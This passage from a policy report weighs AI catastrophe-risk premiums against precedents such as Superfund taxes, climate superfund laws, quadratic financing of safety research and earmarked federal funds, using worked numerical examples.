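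Congress chose the 42 chemicals because manufacturers make many others from them, so it could tax a large industry by collecting at a few points. A fee based only on effective compute would also be easy to collect, but like the Superfund taxes, it wouldn't encourage care. That would matter more for AI than it did for toxic waste, because Superfund left companies liable, while Trout's indemnity would take over the developer's liability.

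### Twenty-six years without the taxes

After the taxes expired, the fund relied on past receipts for almost eight years. Transfers from general revenue then covered most of its annual appropriations, which were roughly $1.2 billion in the years before the taxes returned. The fund also received interest, fines and money the EPA recovered from polluters.

Congress brought back two of the three taxes, at higher rates:

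| Tax | Rate in 1995 | Revived rate | In force again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil and imported petroleum | 9.7 cents a barrel | 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation | From January 2023, with no end date |
| Chemicals | $0.22 to $4.87 a ton | $0.44 to $9.74 a ton | July 2022 to December 2031 |
| Corporate income | 0.12 per cent above $2 million | None | Congress repealed it in 2014 |

Clean-ups seem to have suffered during the gap. By 2021, 49 sites were waiting for money to start construction, according to an EPA briefing. Mathy Stanislaus, who ran the agency's waste office under President Obama, recalled "tremendous backlogs throughout the country" in *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024). The article also cites figures from Lisa Frank of the campaign group Environment America, which show a budget below $1.2 billion in five of the years between 2008 and 2021. A budget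 that stays near $1.2 billion also pays for less work each year as prices rise.

The backlog shows that the programme was short of money, but not that it needed its own tax. The 2021 infrastructure law gave Superfund $3.5 billion from general revenue, and the EPA used about $1 billion of it to clear the backlog within a year. Congress could have approved that money at any time since 1995, and the amount needed was less than the programme's budget for an ordinary year.

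Clean-ups are also slow because polluters fight their bills in court and the engineering takes years. Some of the 1,300 or more Superfund sites have been on the list since the 1980s, so several years of dedicated taxes didn't finish them. A better test would compare the pace of clean-ups at similar sites before and after 1995, allowing for the fact that the easier sites were probably finished first.

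The lapse had a clearer effect on who paid. Oil and chemical companies stopped contributing through the taxes, and general taxpayers took over the cost of sites nobody else would clean up.

Letting an AI premium lapse for 26 years would do more damage than the lapse in the Superfund taxes did. Polluters were still liable after those taxes expired in 1995, so they kept most of their incentive to be careful. If Congress let an AI premium expire but kept the indemnity, developers would have no premium to lower by being careful, and they wouldn't have to fear damages either. Trout's recommended expiry date would be safe only if the indemnity ended with the premium.

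### Half the expected revenue

The revived taxes raised much less than the government had forecast. These are the amounts for fiscal 2024, the budget year that ended on 30 September 2024:

| Tax | Forecast | Available | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | $1,690 million | $473 million | 28 per cent |
| Petroleum | $858 million | $732 million | 85 per cent |
| Both | $2,548 million | $1,205 million | 47 per cent |

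Most of the shortfall was in the chemical tax, which is harder to apply. Petroleum importers count barrels, but an importer of a chemical product may have to work out whether taxable chemicals make up more than a fifth of the product's weight or value, and the supplier may not tell them. Trade groups told Bogardus and Borst that their members were struggling with complicated and partly unfinished tax rules. One group suggested that importers might have stopped bringing in some products to avoid the trouble, but it knew of no member that had done so. A Treasury spokesperson said that such forecasting errors were not unusual for new taxes and that the estimates would improve after the first year.

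The government still expected about $2.2 billion for fiscal 2025, almost twice what had been available the year before. Bogardus and Borst also cited Congressional Budget Office estimates that over about ten years the chemical tax would raise nearly $15 billion and the petroleum tax more than $10.5 billion. If the chemical tax kept raising $473 million a year, it would bring in less than a third of the estimated amount.

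Revenue from AI premiums would be even harder to forecast, because it depends on a risk that nobody can measure and on how developers respond. In the invented example, a developer with $131 billion to lose runs a risk of about 1 in 512 before the premium begins. A forecaster who multiplied that risk by $500 billion would expect about $4.9 billion a year from the five developers. But the premium would make them more careful, so it would raise only $2.5 billion. The public should welcome this shortfall because it means the premium is working, but a research agency that had hired staff for a $4.9 billion budget would have to lay many of them off.

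### How Congress used the new money

According to the EPA, the revived taxes were supposed to add to Superfund's annual appropriation. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 let the agency spend the receipts without a new vote. But for fiscal 2024, Congress cut the programme's appropriation by $744.5 million, from about $1.28 billion to $538 million. The cut equalled about 62% of the roughly $1.2 billion in tax money available that year.

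On these figures, Superfund still had $1.74 billion available from the two sources, well above the previous year's appropriation. But the EPA released only $696 million of the tax money to its programmes that year, slightly less than Congress had cut from the appropriation. Together, the appropriation and the released tax money came to $1.23 billion, compared with about $1.44 billion in fiscal 2023, when the EPA released $160 million of tax money. Regular funding for the programme's work therefore seems to have fallen by about 14 per cent in the year after the petroleum tax returned, while roughly $500 million of tax money remained for later years.

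Total clean-up spending was still well above its level before 2021 because of the $3.5 billion provided by the infrastructure law. The EPA committed about $1 billion a year of that money from fiscal 2022 to 2024 and had used almost all of it by October 2024. The rise in spending therefore came mainly from a single grant of general revenue, and the taxes mostly helped to keep the regular programme going.

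The EPA may also have had more money than it could spend quickly. Susan Bodine, who led its waste office under President George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that the fund's uncommitted balance was due to grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion in a year. She thought the agency should worry more about criticism for not spending its money than about the tax shortfall. Some of the balance may have come from legal settlements, which the EPA can use only for what each settlement covers.

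For fiscal 2025, the EPA proposed to rely more on the taxes. It requested $300 million for long-term clean-ups and nothing for emergency work or enforcement, which tax receipts alone would fund. House and Senate committees proposed about $321 million and $267 million, respectively, for the three activities together. Congress had not passed a full-year budget by mid-February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

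Whether the taxes succeeded depends on what they were for. Frank Pallone, a Democrat who had long campaigned for them, said they would save Americans $1.2 billion in a single year by making polluters pay instead. That saving benefits taxpayers, even if his claim exaggerates how directly the taxes fall on the companies that caused the pollution. But supporters who wanted more sites cleaned up got much less than $1.2 billion a year of extra work.

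The cut also left Superfund more dependent on the taxes. Members of Congress had counted on the taxes to offset much of a nearly $1 billion reduction in the EPA's whole budget, before they knew that receipts would be less than half the forecast. Republicans introduced bills to repeal both taxes, and if one passed, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. A safety research programme could face the same problem if Congress used the premium as a reason to withdraw its existing funding and the premium then raised less than expected.

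### Billing AI companies after the harm

Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, proposed a different scheme that shares Superfund's name but charges companies only after harm has occurred. States would adapt Vermont's Climate Superfund Act to AI. That law, passed in May 2024, charges large fossil fuel companies for part of the state's cost of adapting to climate change. Each company's share depends on its production and refining between 1995 and 2024, according to VermontBiz's *Judge hears arguments in first court challenge to climate superfund law* (2026).

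Frazier imagines a marked rise in cyberattacks over five years. If a state could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, it would charge the developers for part of the public money it had spent on recovery. He would also charge large companies whose use of AI had caused unemployment. He answers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay by comparing developers to carmakers, which aren't liable for accidents caused solely by drivers but are responsible for defective cars. He argues that a developer that can't make its model resistant to serious misuse should not release it.

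In this scheme the state pays for the damage first and the developers repay it, so the revenue has an obvious use. The state doesn't have to estimate a future loss or protect a growing balance from other uses. But it has to raise the money up front, and the developers may not be able to repay it.

It also has to decide how much each developer owes. Frazier thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because a few companies make the most advanced and popular models. However, it is much easier to divide responsibility for climate change, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company's oil it came from. A company's share of emissions is therefore a reasonable measure of its share of the harm. Two AI models with equal numbers of users could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

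Charging by market share could make developers less careful. If five equal developers had to split a $500 billion loss, the government might recover all of it instead of the $131 billion that one company could pay. But a developer that reduced its own risk would receive only a fifth of the benefit. It would minimize its own costs by spending about $224 million a year on care, which would leave its yearly risk at about 1 in 447, slightly higher than under ordinary liability. Frazier's scheme would need to connect each bill to the harm done by a particular developer's models, which he acknowledges is "a big if".

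### The climate laws in court

Frazier advised AI policymakers to watch how Vermont's law and others like it fared in court, and by late 2026 they were faring badly. Two federal judges struck down New York's law, also from 2024, within four weeks of each other. It would have collected $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases, and spent the money on public works such as drainage and roads.

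The first ruling came on 31 August in *West Virginia v. James*. Brenda Sannes, the chief judge of the US trial court for northern New York, held that the federal Clean Air Act pre-empts the law, so the state cannot enforce it. Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion on 23 September. Both judges also found that charging foreign producers would interfere with US foreign policy. New York filed notices of appeal on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026).

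Vermont's law remained in effect in the autumn while a federal court considered challenges to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by December.

The Supreme Court could change the position of both states. In October it heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, which asks whether federal law blocks a Colorado city and county from suing oil companies over climate damage. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* pointed out that Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the other eight justices could split evenly, which would let Boulder's lawsuit continue. A very broad ruling for the companies could further damage the Vermont and New York laws, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The case was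 still undecided on 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul's *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026) discussed what the decision might mean for New York.

### Can a bill for the past change behaviour?

New York had defended its law by arguing that a charge for past emissions would not affect future production. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument about prices, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) quoted and disputed. An oil company owes the same amount for its past emissions however much it produces now, so the charge doesn't make another barrel more expensive to produce. RealClearWire's opinion article *Liability for Climate Change an Inequitable Economic Disaster* (2025) claimed instead that such liability would severely cut present and future production.

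Stiglitz's argument is sound for a charge that nobody expected and nobody expects to recur. But a company that foresees another such law in 20 years has a reason to change what it does today. For AI, that incentive would be the main attraction, because a bill that developers expect before they train a model could lead them to make it safer, and a surprise bill after a catastrophe would come too late for that.

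Sannes rejected New York's argument without deciding which economists were right. She relied on earlier cases in which courts had treated an obligation to pay compensation as a way of regulating conduct. Frazier wants the threat of a bill to make AI developers slow down or change their plans, so a state that copied his idea could hardly claim, as New York did, that it was only recovering costs.

The New York rulings depend on the Clean Air Act and on a long history of federal control over pollution that crosses state borders. AI doesn't appear to have a comparable federal law yet. If Congress passed one that left no room for state charges, developers could use the rulings' reasoning against a state AI superfund.

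The rulings also don't decide whether a state may charge companies for conduct that was legal at the time. Frazier himself raised this doubt about Vermont's law. In New York, the first ruling left the companies' claims about due process, the taking of property and excessive fines undecided, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. Moore* lists constitutional claims against Vermont's law, including an objection to "retroactive penalties" for lawful emissions.

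A federal AI premium would avoid most of these difficulties. Pre-emption limits the states, not Congress, and an annual premium charges developers for the risk they are creating now. Before any catastrophe, Congress could also pass a law requiring developers to pay after one, as it did with the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums. Developers would then know about the charge in time to act on it, and would have less reason to complain that the government had changed the rules afterwards.

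Writing the law only after the harm could also leave victims without money for years. Even without the lawsuits, New York had until June 2028 to send out its first bills, three and a half years after the governor signed the law. Boulder sued in 2018 and still hasn't had a trial.

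## Should premiums pay for safety research, and who would choose the projects?

Some of the premium revenue should probably go to safety research, because developers have too little reason to pay for discoveries that their rivals can use. The amount should depend on what the research can achieve rather than on how much the premium raises. Trout would let developers direct the money by contributing to the projects they want. A handful of companies could easily abuse that arrangement, so a public agency should probably choose most of the projects.

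### Why developers buy too little research

Suppose a research programme costing $200 million a year would lower each hypothetical developer's yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,250, and each developer keeps spending $500 million on care. The combined yearly risk falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which reduces expected losses by $0.5 billion a year. Each premium falls from $500 million to $400 million, so total revenue falls from $2.5 billion to $2 billion.

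The programme costs $200 million and saves $500 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would save only $100 million, because the other $400 million would go to its rivals. The premium gives a developer a reason to reduce only the harm that its own models might do, so research that helps everyone can still go unfunded.

The five could split the bill at $40 million each, and each would come out $60 million ahead. But any one of them would do even better by letting the other four pay and using the results for free. Economists call research like this a public good because one company's use of a result doesn't leave less for the others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using a result once it is known.

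Trout expects the problem to be worst for exploratory work, such as new ways of building AI systems that engineers could prove safe. That work is expensive at the start, and a rival can copy an algorithm more easily than a factory. Developers already have good reason to fund some other safety work that wins customers by improving the product, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers.

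The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority, though a survey of opinions can't measure a shortfall. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites OpenAI, which announced in 2023 that a new safety team would get 20 per cent of the company's computing budget and disbanded the team less than a year later.

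Developers have also pooled a little money voluntarily. Leading companies and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer owned by the developers could do much more, because it would collect the savings from all of them. He doubts, however, that an insurer would pay for speculative techniques with no bearing on its customers' existing products.

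### How much research to buy

The government should keep adding to the research budget as long as another dollar reduces expected losses by more than a dollar. If R is yearly research spending and q(R) is the combined yearly chance of a catastrophe, it should stop where

−q′(R)L = 1

This is the same rule a developer follows in deciding how much care to take, applied to the whole industry's risk. The rule doesn't depend on how much the premium raises.

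Suppose that research gets less productive as the budget grows, because the agency funds the best projects first:

| Yearly research spending | Combined yearly risk | Expected losses and premium revenue | Research plus expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 per cent | $2,500 million | $2,500 million |
| $200 million | 0.40 per cent | $2,000 million | $2,200 million |
| $400 million | 0.35 per cent | $1,750 million | $2,150 million |
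| $600 million | 0.32 per cent | $1,600 million | $2,200 million |
| $1,500 million | 0.30 per cent | $1,500 million | $3,000 million |

The best budget in the table is $400 million. Raising it to $600 million would cost another $200 million and save only $150 million. If a law reserved every premium for research, spending would settle at $1.5 billion, where the budget equals the premium revenue that remains after research has lowered the risk. Research and expected losses together would then cost $850 million a year more than they need to.

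The right research budget could also exceed the premium revenue, and other taxes would then have to cover the rest. The right budget would be smaller if the government would otherwise use the premiums to cut income tax. At the earlier figure of $1.25 of benefit per dollar of tax cuts, the second $200 million of research would provide only as much benefit as a tax cut of the same size.

Useful research makes the government's yearly accounts look worse. In a year without a catastrophe, the first $200 million programme costs the Treasury $700 million, made up of $200 million in grants and $500 million in lost premiums. In return, the government is less likely to face a $500 billion bill, but that benefit doesn't show up in its cash receipts.

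An agency could not work out the real table from any of this. It would have to guess how much a project might reduce the risk, and developers may know more about that than officials do. Trout's plan is meant to use the developers' knowledge.

### Trout's matching plan

Trout recommends spending premium revenue on AI programmes in the public interest, including one that matches developers' own contributions to research. Developers and their partner institutions would propose projects. Each developer would give whatever it liked to whichever projects it liked, and the government would add money according to a formula called Quadratic Financing. The formula comes from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018). If the contributions to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, its total funding is

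F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions, in millions, add up to 4. Squaring that sum gives the project $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government pays nothing. The formula gives more to widely supported projects on the assumption that many companies would benefit from them, and that each is therefore tempted to let the others pay.

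Each extra dollar from a developer raises the project's funding by the sum of the square roots of all the contributions, divided by the square root of that developer's own contribution. With five equal contributors, an extra dollar brings the project $5. Each developer gets a fifth of the total saving on premiums, so it keeps giving until another $5 of research saves the whole industry $5, which is where the government would want it to stop. Buterin and colleagues proved that the result also holds when some contributors care about a project more than others, provided that each acts only in its own interest.

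To reach the best budget in the table, each developer would give $16 million, for a total of $80 million, and the government would add $320 million. That would leave more than $1.4 billion of premium revenue for other uses.

Trout's scheme has an advantage over most uses of the formula. Research on preventing catastrophes could benefit almost everybody, and asking everybody to contribute would be hopeless. Because the premium charges a few companies for the expected harm, only those companies have to reveal what they think the research is worth. But their contributions reflect the value of the research only if the premium is accurate. If a developer's premium fell by only 50 cents for each dollar of harm that research prevented, developers would stop contributing at the point where another dollar of research prevented $2 of harm. In the example, they would fund about $200 million of research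 instead of $400 million.

Developers would also have no reason to support research that might reveal new dangers. Suppose a $10 million study had an even chance of showing that every developer's risk was twice as high as the experts had thought. The public would want to know, but the developers could face another $2.5 billion a year in premiums. Buterin and colleagues discuss a version of the formula that lets people make negative contributions to reduce the funding of projects they dislike, which would allow the developers to pay to stop the study.

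### Quadratic Financing with five developers

Most experience with the formula comes from Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, where a typical round distributes $50,000 to $200,000. The $320 million match in the example would be 1,600 times the top of that range.

Five developers can never draw more than $4 of public money for each dollar they give, which would avoid one of Gitcoin's difficulties. If 1,000 people give $1 each, the formula awards $1 million, so a popular project can exhaust almost any budget. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds that lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the matching money required by the formula exceeded the available pool in less than four days.

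The government could also fairly easily stop a developer from posing as several contributors. The temptation is strong, because a company that gave $4 million through four subsidiaries would get $16 million for its project. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated that a related weakness in quadratic voting would let an attacker outvote the honest voters of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for about $75,000 by splitting the money among many accounts. Under ordinary voting by wealth, the attack would cost roughly 4,000 times as much. Gitcoin tries to prevent such splitting by checking identities through social media accounts and payments, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). The government would already know which companies owed premiums and could accept contributions only from them.

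Collusion is harder to stop, and it is easier to arrange when there are few developers. Suppose two developers each have $10 million to give and a favourite project that helps nobody else. If each supports only its own, each project gets $10 million. If they agree to give $5 million to each project, each project gets $20 million, and the government pays half. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same trade in quadratic voting, where it raises each voter's influence by a factor of √2, which is squared to give the doubling here.

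An auditor would struggle to tell this trade from honest agreement, since two developers might both need both projects. Pasquini had the same difficulty with Gitcoin. At least 20 per cent of the contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated, which could mean collusion or shared interests.

Buterin and colleagues thought that cartels would often collapse because members would stop paying while still taking their share, but whether that happens depends on the size of the match. Suppose all five developers set up a sham project and divide its funding equally. Each puts in $1 million, the project gets $25 million, and each takes out $5 million. A developer that stops contributing is worse off, because it saves $1 million but the project's funding falls to $16 million and the developer's share to $3.2 million.

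A smaller match would break up this cartel. Buterin and colleagues also describe a limited version, in which a fraction α of each project's funding follows the formula and the rest is an unmatched sum of contributions:

F = α(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + c₂ + …)

With α at 0.1, the sham project would get $7 million and pay out $1.4 million to each developer. A developer that stopped contributing would save $1 million and lose only $360,000, so the cartel would probably collapse. But the smaller match would also reduce funding for honest research. An extra dollar from one of five equal developers would bring a project $1.40 instead of $5. Developers would then support only research that saved the industry at least $3.57 per dollar, and the first $200 million of research in the example saves $2.50 per dollar. With so few contributors, a match small enough to discourage cartels would also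 fund little research.

Companies can favour one another's projects without any secret agreement. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) showed that the formula spends too much when contributors care about one another's gains. Some large technology companies own stakes in frontier developers. If such a company contributes partly to lower the developer's premium, the formula counts the same saving twice.

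Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who ran Gitcoin rounds but didn't work for the platform, and six complained that the formula favoured popular projects over good ones. The researchers designed a replacement that gives more weight to agreement between different social groups. In roughly its first year and a half, 32 of 38 rounds used it, alone or mixed with the original formula. All eight managers thought it distributed money better, but the sample was small and the researchers were assessing their own design. The new formula might not suit AI developers, because five well-informed developers might well choose the same projects. Gitcoin groups donors by the projects they support, and one manager complained that this penalized people who had independently reached the same conclusion.

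Trout acknowledges the need for defences against collusion and for more tests, but he expects projects to need little vetting because developers can already see from the premium which risks to reduce. This seems too optimistic. A premium doesn't stop developers from describing ordinary product work as safety research and charging the government 80 per cent of the cost. Even Gitcoin, which spends far less, has managers who decide which projects may take part.

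### Grants from a public agency

An agency could instead invite proposals and choose among them with the help of outside experts, as governments do for most academic research. Advocates of spending the vaccine fund's surplus on safety studies had roughly this kind of grant in mind. Britain's gambling levy also pays for research.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a small working example of a safety research fund. In February 2026, it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the computer scientists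 Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter as members of the project's expert advisory board.

An agency can fund studies that developers would want to stop and approaches that no developer currently uses, and it can require everyone it funds to publish. However, officials may know less than developers about which problems matter inside a frontier laboratory, and they may choose safe, fashionable projects. An agency could ask developers to pay part of the cost of some projects. If several contributed to a project, that would be evidence of demand, but the agency could still reject it or set the size of the grant itself.

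### A tax credit

Haykel's proposal would leave the choice of projects to each developer. A company would get a tax credit worth 25 per cent of its spending on safety and security research if it spent more than it had the year before, published its findings, and maintained a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme. Unlike a credit for premiums paid, a credit for research wouldn't weaken the premium's incentive, because a riskier developer wouldn't get more money back.

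A 25 per cent credit would probably be too small for research that mainly helps rivals. A developer would still pay 75 cents for each dollar of research, but even the first $200 million in the example saves each developer only 50 cents per dollar. The credit would have to be about 80 per cent to persuade one of five equal developers to buy the best amount of research, the same share that the government pays under Quadratic Financing.

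The rate in the proposal is also unclear. In Haykel's example, a developer spends $40 million on research and can exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the exemption would save it $2.1 million. A true credit of 25 per cent would cut its tax bill by $10 million. Haykel suggests that developers with no profits could receive the credit in cash or sell it.

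The rule that spending must rise each year is meant to keep the government from paying for existing research. It works only if the credit applies to the increase alone. If a company raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million and earned a 25 per cent credit on the whole amount, the government would give up $10 million of tax for $1 million of new research.

According to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel would combine research credits with credits for buyers of safe AI products, rising tax penalties for companies that break the rules, and public safety research funded by those penalties. The penalties would raise the least money when companies were obeying the rules, which might be when the remaining safety problems were the hard ones that need public research.

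### Paying for research that would have happened anyway

Public money can replace private money under any of these schemes. Suppose developers would have spent $80 million a year on shared research but stop when the government starts spending $200 million. Total research rises by only $120 million. The developers and their shareholders keep the $80 million, so it isn't wasted, but the public gets less new research than it paid for. If the government could have used the money to cut income tax, moving the $80 million to the developers has a net cost of about $20 million.

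Nobody appears to have measured how much of this happens in AI safety. The Alignment Project is weak evidence that public programmes can attract private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Those companies might have spent the same money on safety elsewhere.

An agency can reduce the problem, and the risk of paying developers to make their models more powerful, by avoiding research that has obvious commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It made models better behaved and much easier to sell. If a similar discovery cut the risk from each use of a model by 20 per cent but led people to use the models 25 per cent more, the total risk would be unchanged. An accurate premium would restrain this growth in use, because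 a developer whose total risk rose would pay more.

### Who would influence the choices

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. The company said its money would not influence which projects the institute selected, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That may be true, but people running a programme have a reason not to upset a donor who might give again. Compulsory premiums reduce this pressure, because a developer can't withhold its payment when it dislikes a study. Quadratic Financing would give up that advantage by letting the developers decide where the money goes.

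Many of the independent experts answering Trout's surveys would probably be safety researchers. If premium revenue paid for their work, they too would have a conflict of interest, because giving higher estimates of the risk would help raise their own budgets. Paying them for honest answers would counteract that incentive, but in the example each 10% rise in the estimates would bring in up to $250 million more a year. Congress could avoid the conflict by setting the research budget separately from the revenue.

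### How much the field can spend

Private funders have been increasing their spending quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform that also makes grants, gives these rough estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
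| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight others | About $32 million | About $238 million |
| Total | About $566 million | About $1,850 million |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient's $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Both totals include training, policy work and new organizations as well as research. Neither includes developers' internal spending on safety, which could be large but would be hard to separate from product development.

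Identifiable public grants are much smaller. The Alignment Project has just over £27 million, part of it from companies and philanthropies. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, committed $1 million to four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). *A Genealogy of AI Safety* claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the government money includes the budgets of national AI institutes, which do much of their work themselves.

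On these figures, premium revenue of $2.5 billion a year would be more than four times what the listed funders gave in 2025. If an agency spent it all on grants of £1 million, the top of the Alignment Project's usual range, it would have to make almost 2,000 grants a year. It would need people to judge the proposals and enough good researchers to write them.

Recent grants suggest that the field can absorb more money than it used to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended about $63 million, though it had also gained a second wealthy donor. Coefficient made a single grant of $160 million in July. Money can also be spent faster on computing power than on hiring. In October, NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to UK safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million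 in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser expects overall federal research funding to fall in 2027, so scientists from other fields in the United States may also be looking for work.

Private funding is also fragile. Coefficient, which gets most of its money from one couple, provided more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. A public programme would be worth having as a second large source even if it began with a small part of the premium revenue. It could record how many good proposals it turned away for lack of money, which would help Congress decide whether to increase its funding.

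## Would the money stay where the law puts it?

A law can reserve premiums for research or victims, but it can't guarantee that either will get the money. US governments have left earmarked money unspent, counted it as savings so they could spend more elsewhere, used it for other things, and cut other funding for the earmarked purpose. Brett and Keen's argument for earmarking assumes that successors in office can't easily undo it, but Congress can change almost any earmark by passing another law. Most protections only make such changes slower or harder.

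### The Nuclear Waste Fund

Owners of US nuclear plants began paying the government in 1983 to dispose of their used fuel. The fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, according to the National Law Review's *DC Circuit Denies Rehearing Nuclear Waste Fee Decision*. The government was supposed to have a permanent site ready by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the law didn't let the Department of Energy consider anywhere else, but the department abandoned the project in 2010.

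The programme had taken in $62.9 billion by September 2025 and spent $11.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. In the year ending that month, it earned about $1.9 billion, almost all from interest and similar income, and spent $22 million.

This money stayed in the waste fund, but the law reserved it for a job that the government had stopped doing. Plants still store the waste themselves, and the government compensates them for breaking its promise. That compensation comes from a general account for court awards, so taxpayers are paying for storage while the waste fund grows.

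The owners also went to court over the fee. The law required the energy secretary to decide each year whether it was too high or too low. In 2013 he reported that he couldn't tell, because the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. Judge Silberman (2013), in *Natl Assoc., Reg. Util Commiss v. Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero until he could make a proper assessment or Congress passed a new plan. Collection of the fee, about $750 million a year, stopped in May 2014, according to Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund*.

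An AI premium could face the same risk if the law described it as a payment for research. If the research programme stalled, developers could argue that they were paying for nothing. If a court then suspended the premium but left the indemnity in place, developers would lose their main financial reason to be careful. Their argument would be much weaker if the law defined the premium as the price of the risk and dealt with the spending separately.

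### Savings on paper in the Crime Victims Fund

Fines from federal criminals go into the Crime Victims Fund, which supports state compensation schemes and services such as women's shelters. The law allows the fund to give out its whole balance each year. But large corporate fines make its income erratic, so since 2000 Congress has set a yearly limit on spending. Money above the limit stays in the fund.

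These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Crime Victims Fund (CVF)* (2024):

| Budget year | Paid in | Spending limit | Balance at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2014 | $3.6 billion | $0.7 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 2017 | $6.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 2018 | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $9.2 billion |
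| 2023 | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.0 billion |

The limit steadied payments, but it also gave Congress a way around its own budget rules. Those rules usually restrict the total Congress can approve in its yearly spending bills, and money that an earlier law allows an agency to spend doesn't count towards that total. But if a yearly bill blocks some of that spending, the official estimate treats the blocked amount as a saving, and the bill can spend that much more on something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules Pertaining to Changes in Mandatory Program Spending in Appropriations Bills* (2026) explains that this works even when the blocked money stays available for later years.

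The 2018 limit on Crime Victims Fund spending counted as a saving of $10.2 billion. The Senate Budget Committee's Republican staff pointed out in *Changes in Mandatory Programs* (2018) that it wouldn't reduce payments over ten years. The limit expired after a year, so Congress could block much of the same money again and claim another saving. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Senate Budget Committee Reports Crime Victims Fund Legislation* cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that the fund supplied over half of the $19 billion in offsets of this general kind for 2015.

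Congress therefore had a reason to keep a large balance rather than spend it on victims. It adopted a rule for 2016 that capped the offsets from this fund at $10.8 billion, but the rule is no longer in force. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would stop Congress from using the balance as an offset.

When the fund's income fell, its grants became unstable. California's main grant rose from $52 million in 2014 to $397 million in 2018 and then fell to $87 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fluctuating Balance of the Crime Victims Fund* (2025). The Office for Victims of Crime's chart of yearly balances, *FY 2007* (2025), shows that the balance had recovered to $3.5 billion by September 2025. But the Senate Appropriations Committee still expressed concern about the fund's health in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies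 Appropriations Bill, 2027*. In Indiana, domestic violence services were losing $6 million, according to WRTV's *'It's heartbreaking'* (2026). The House had passed a bill to stabilize the fund, but the bill had stalled in the Senate by June.

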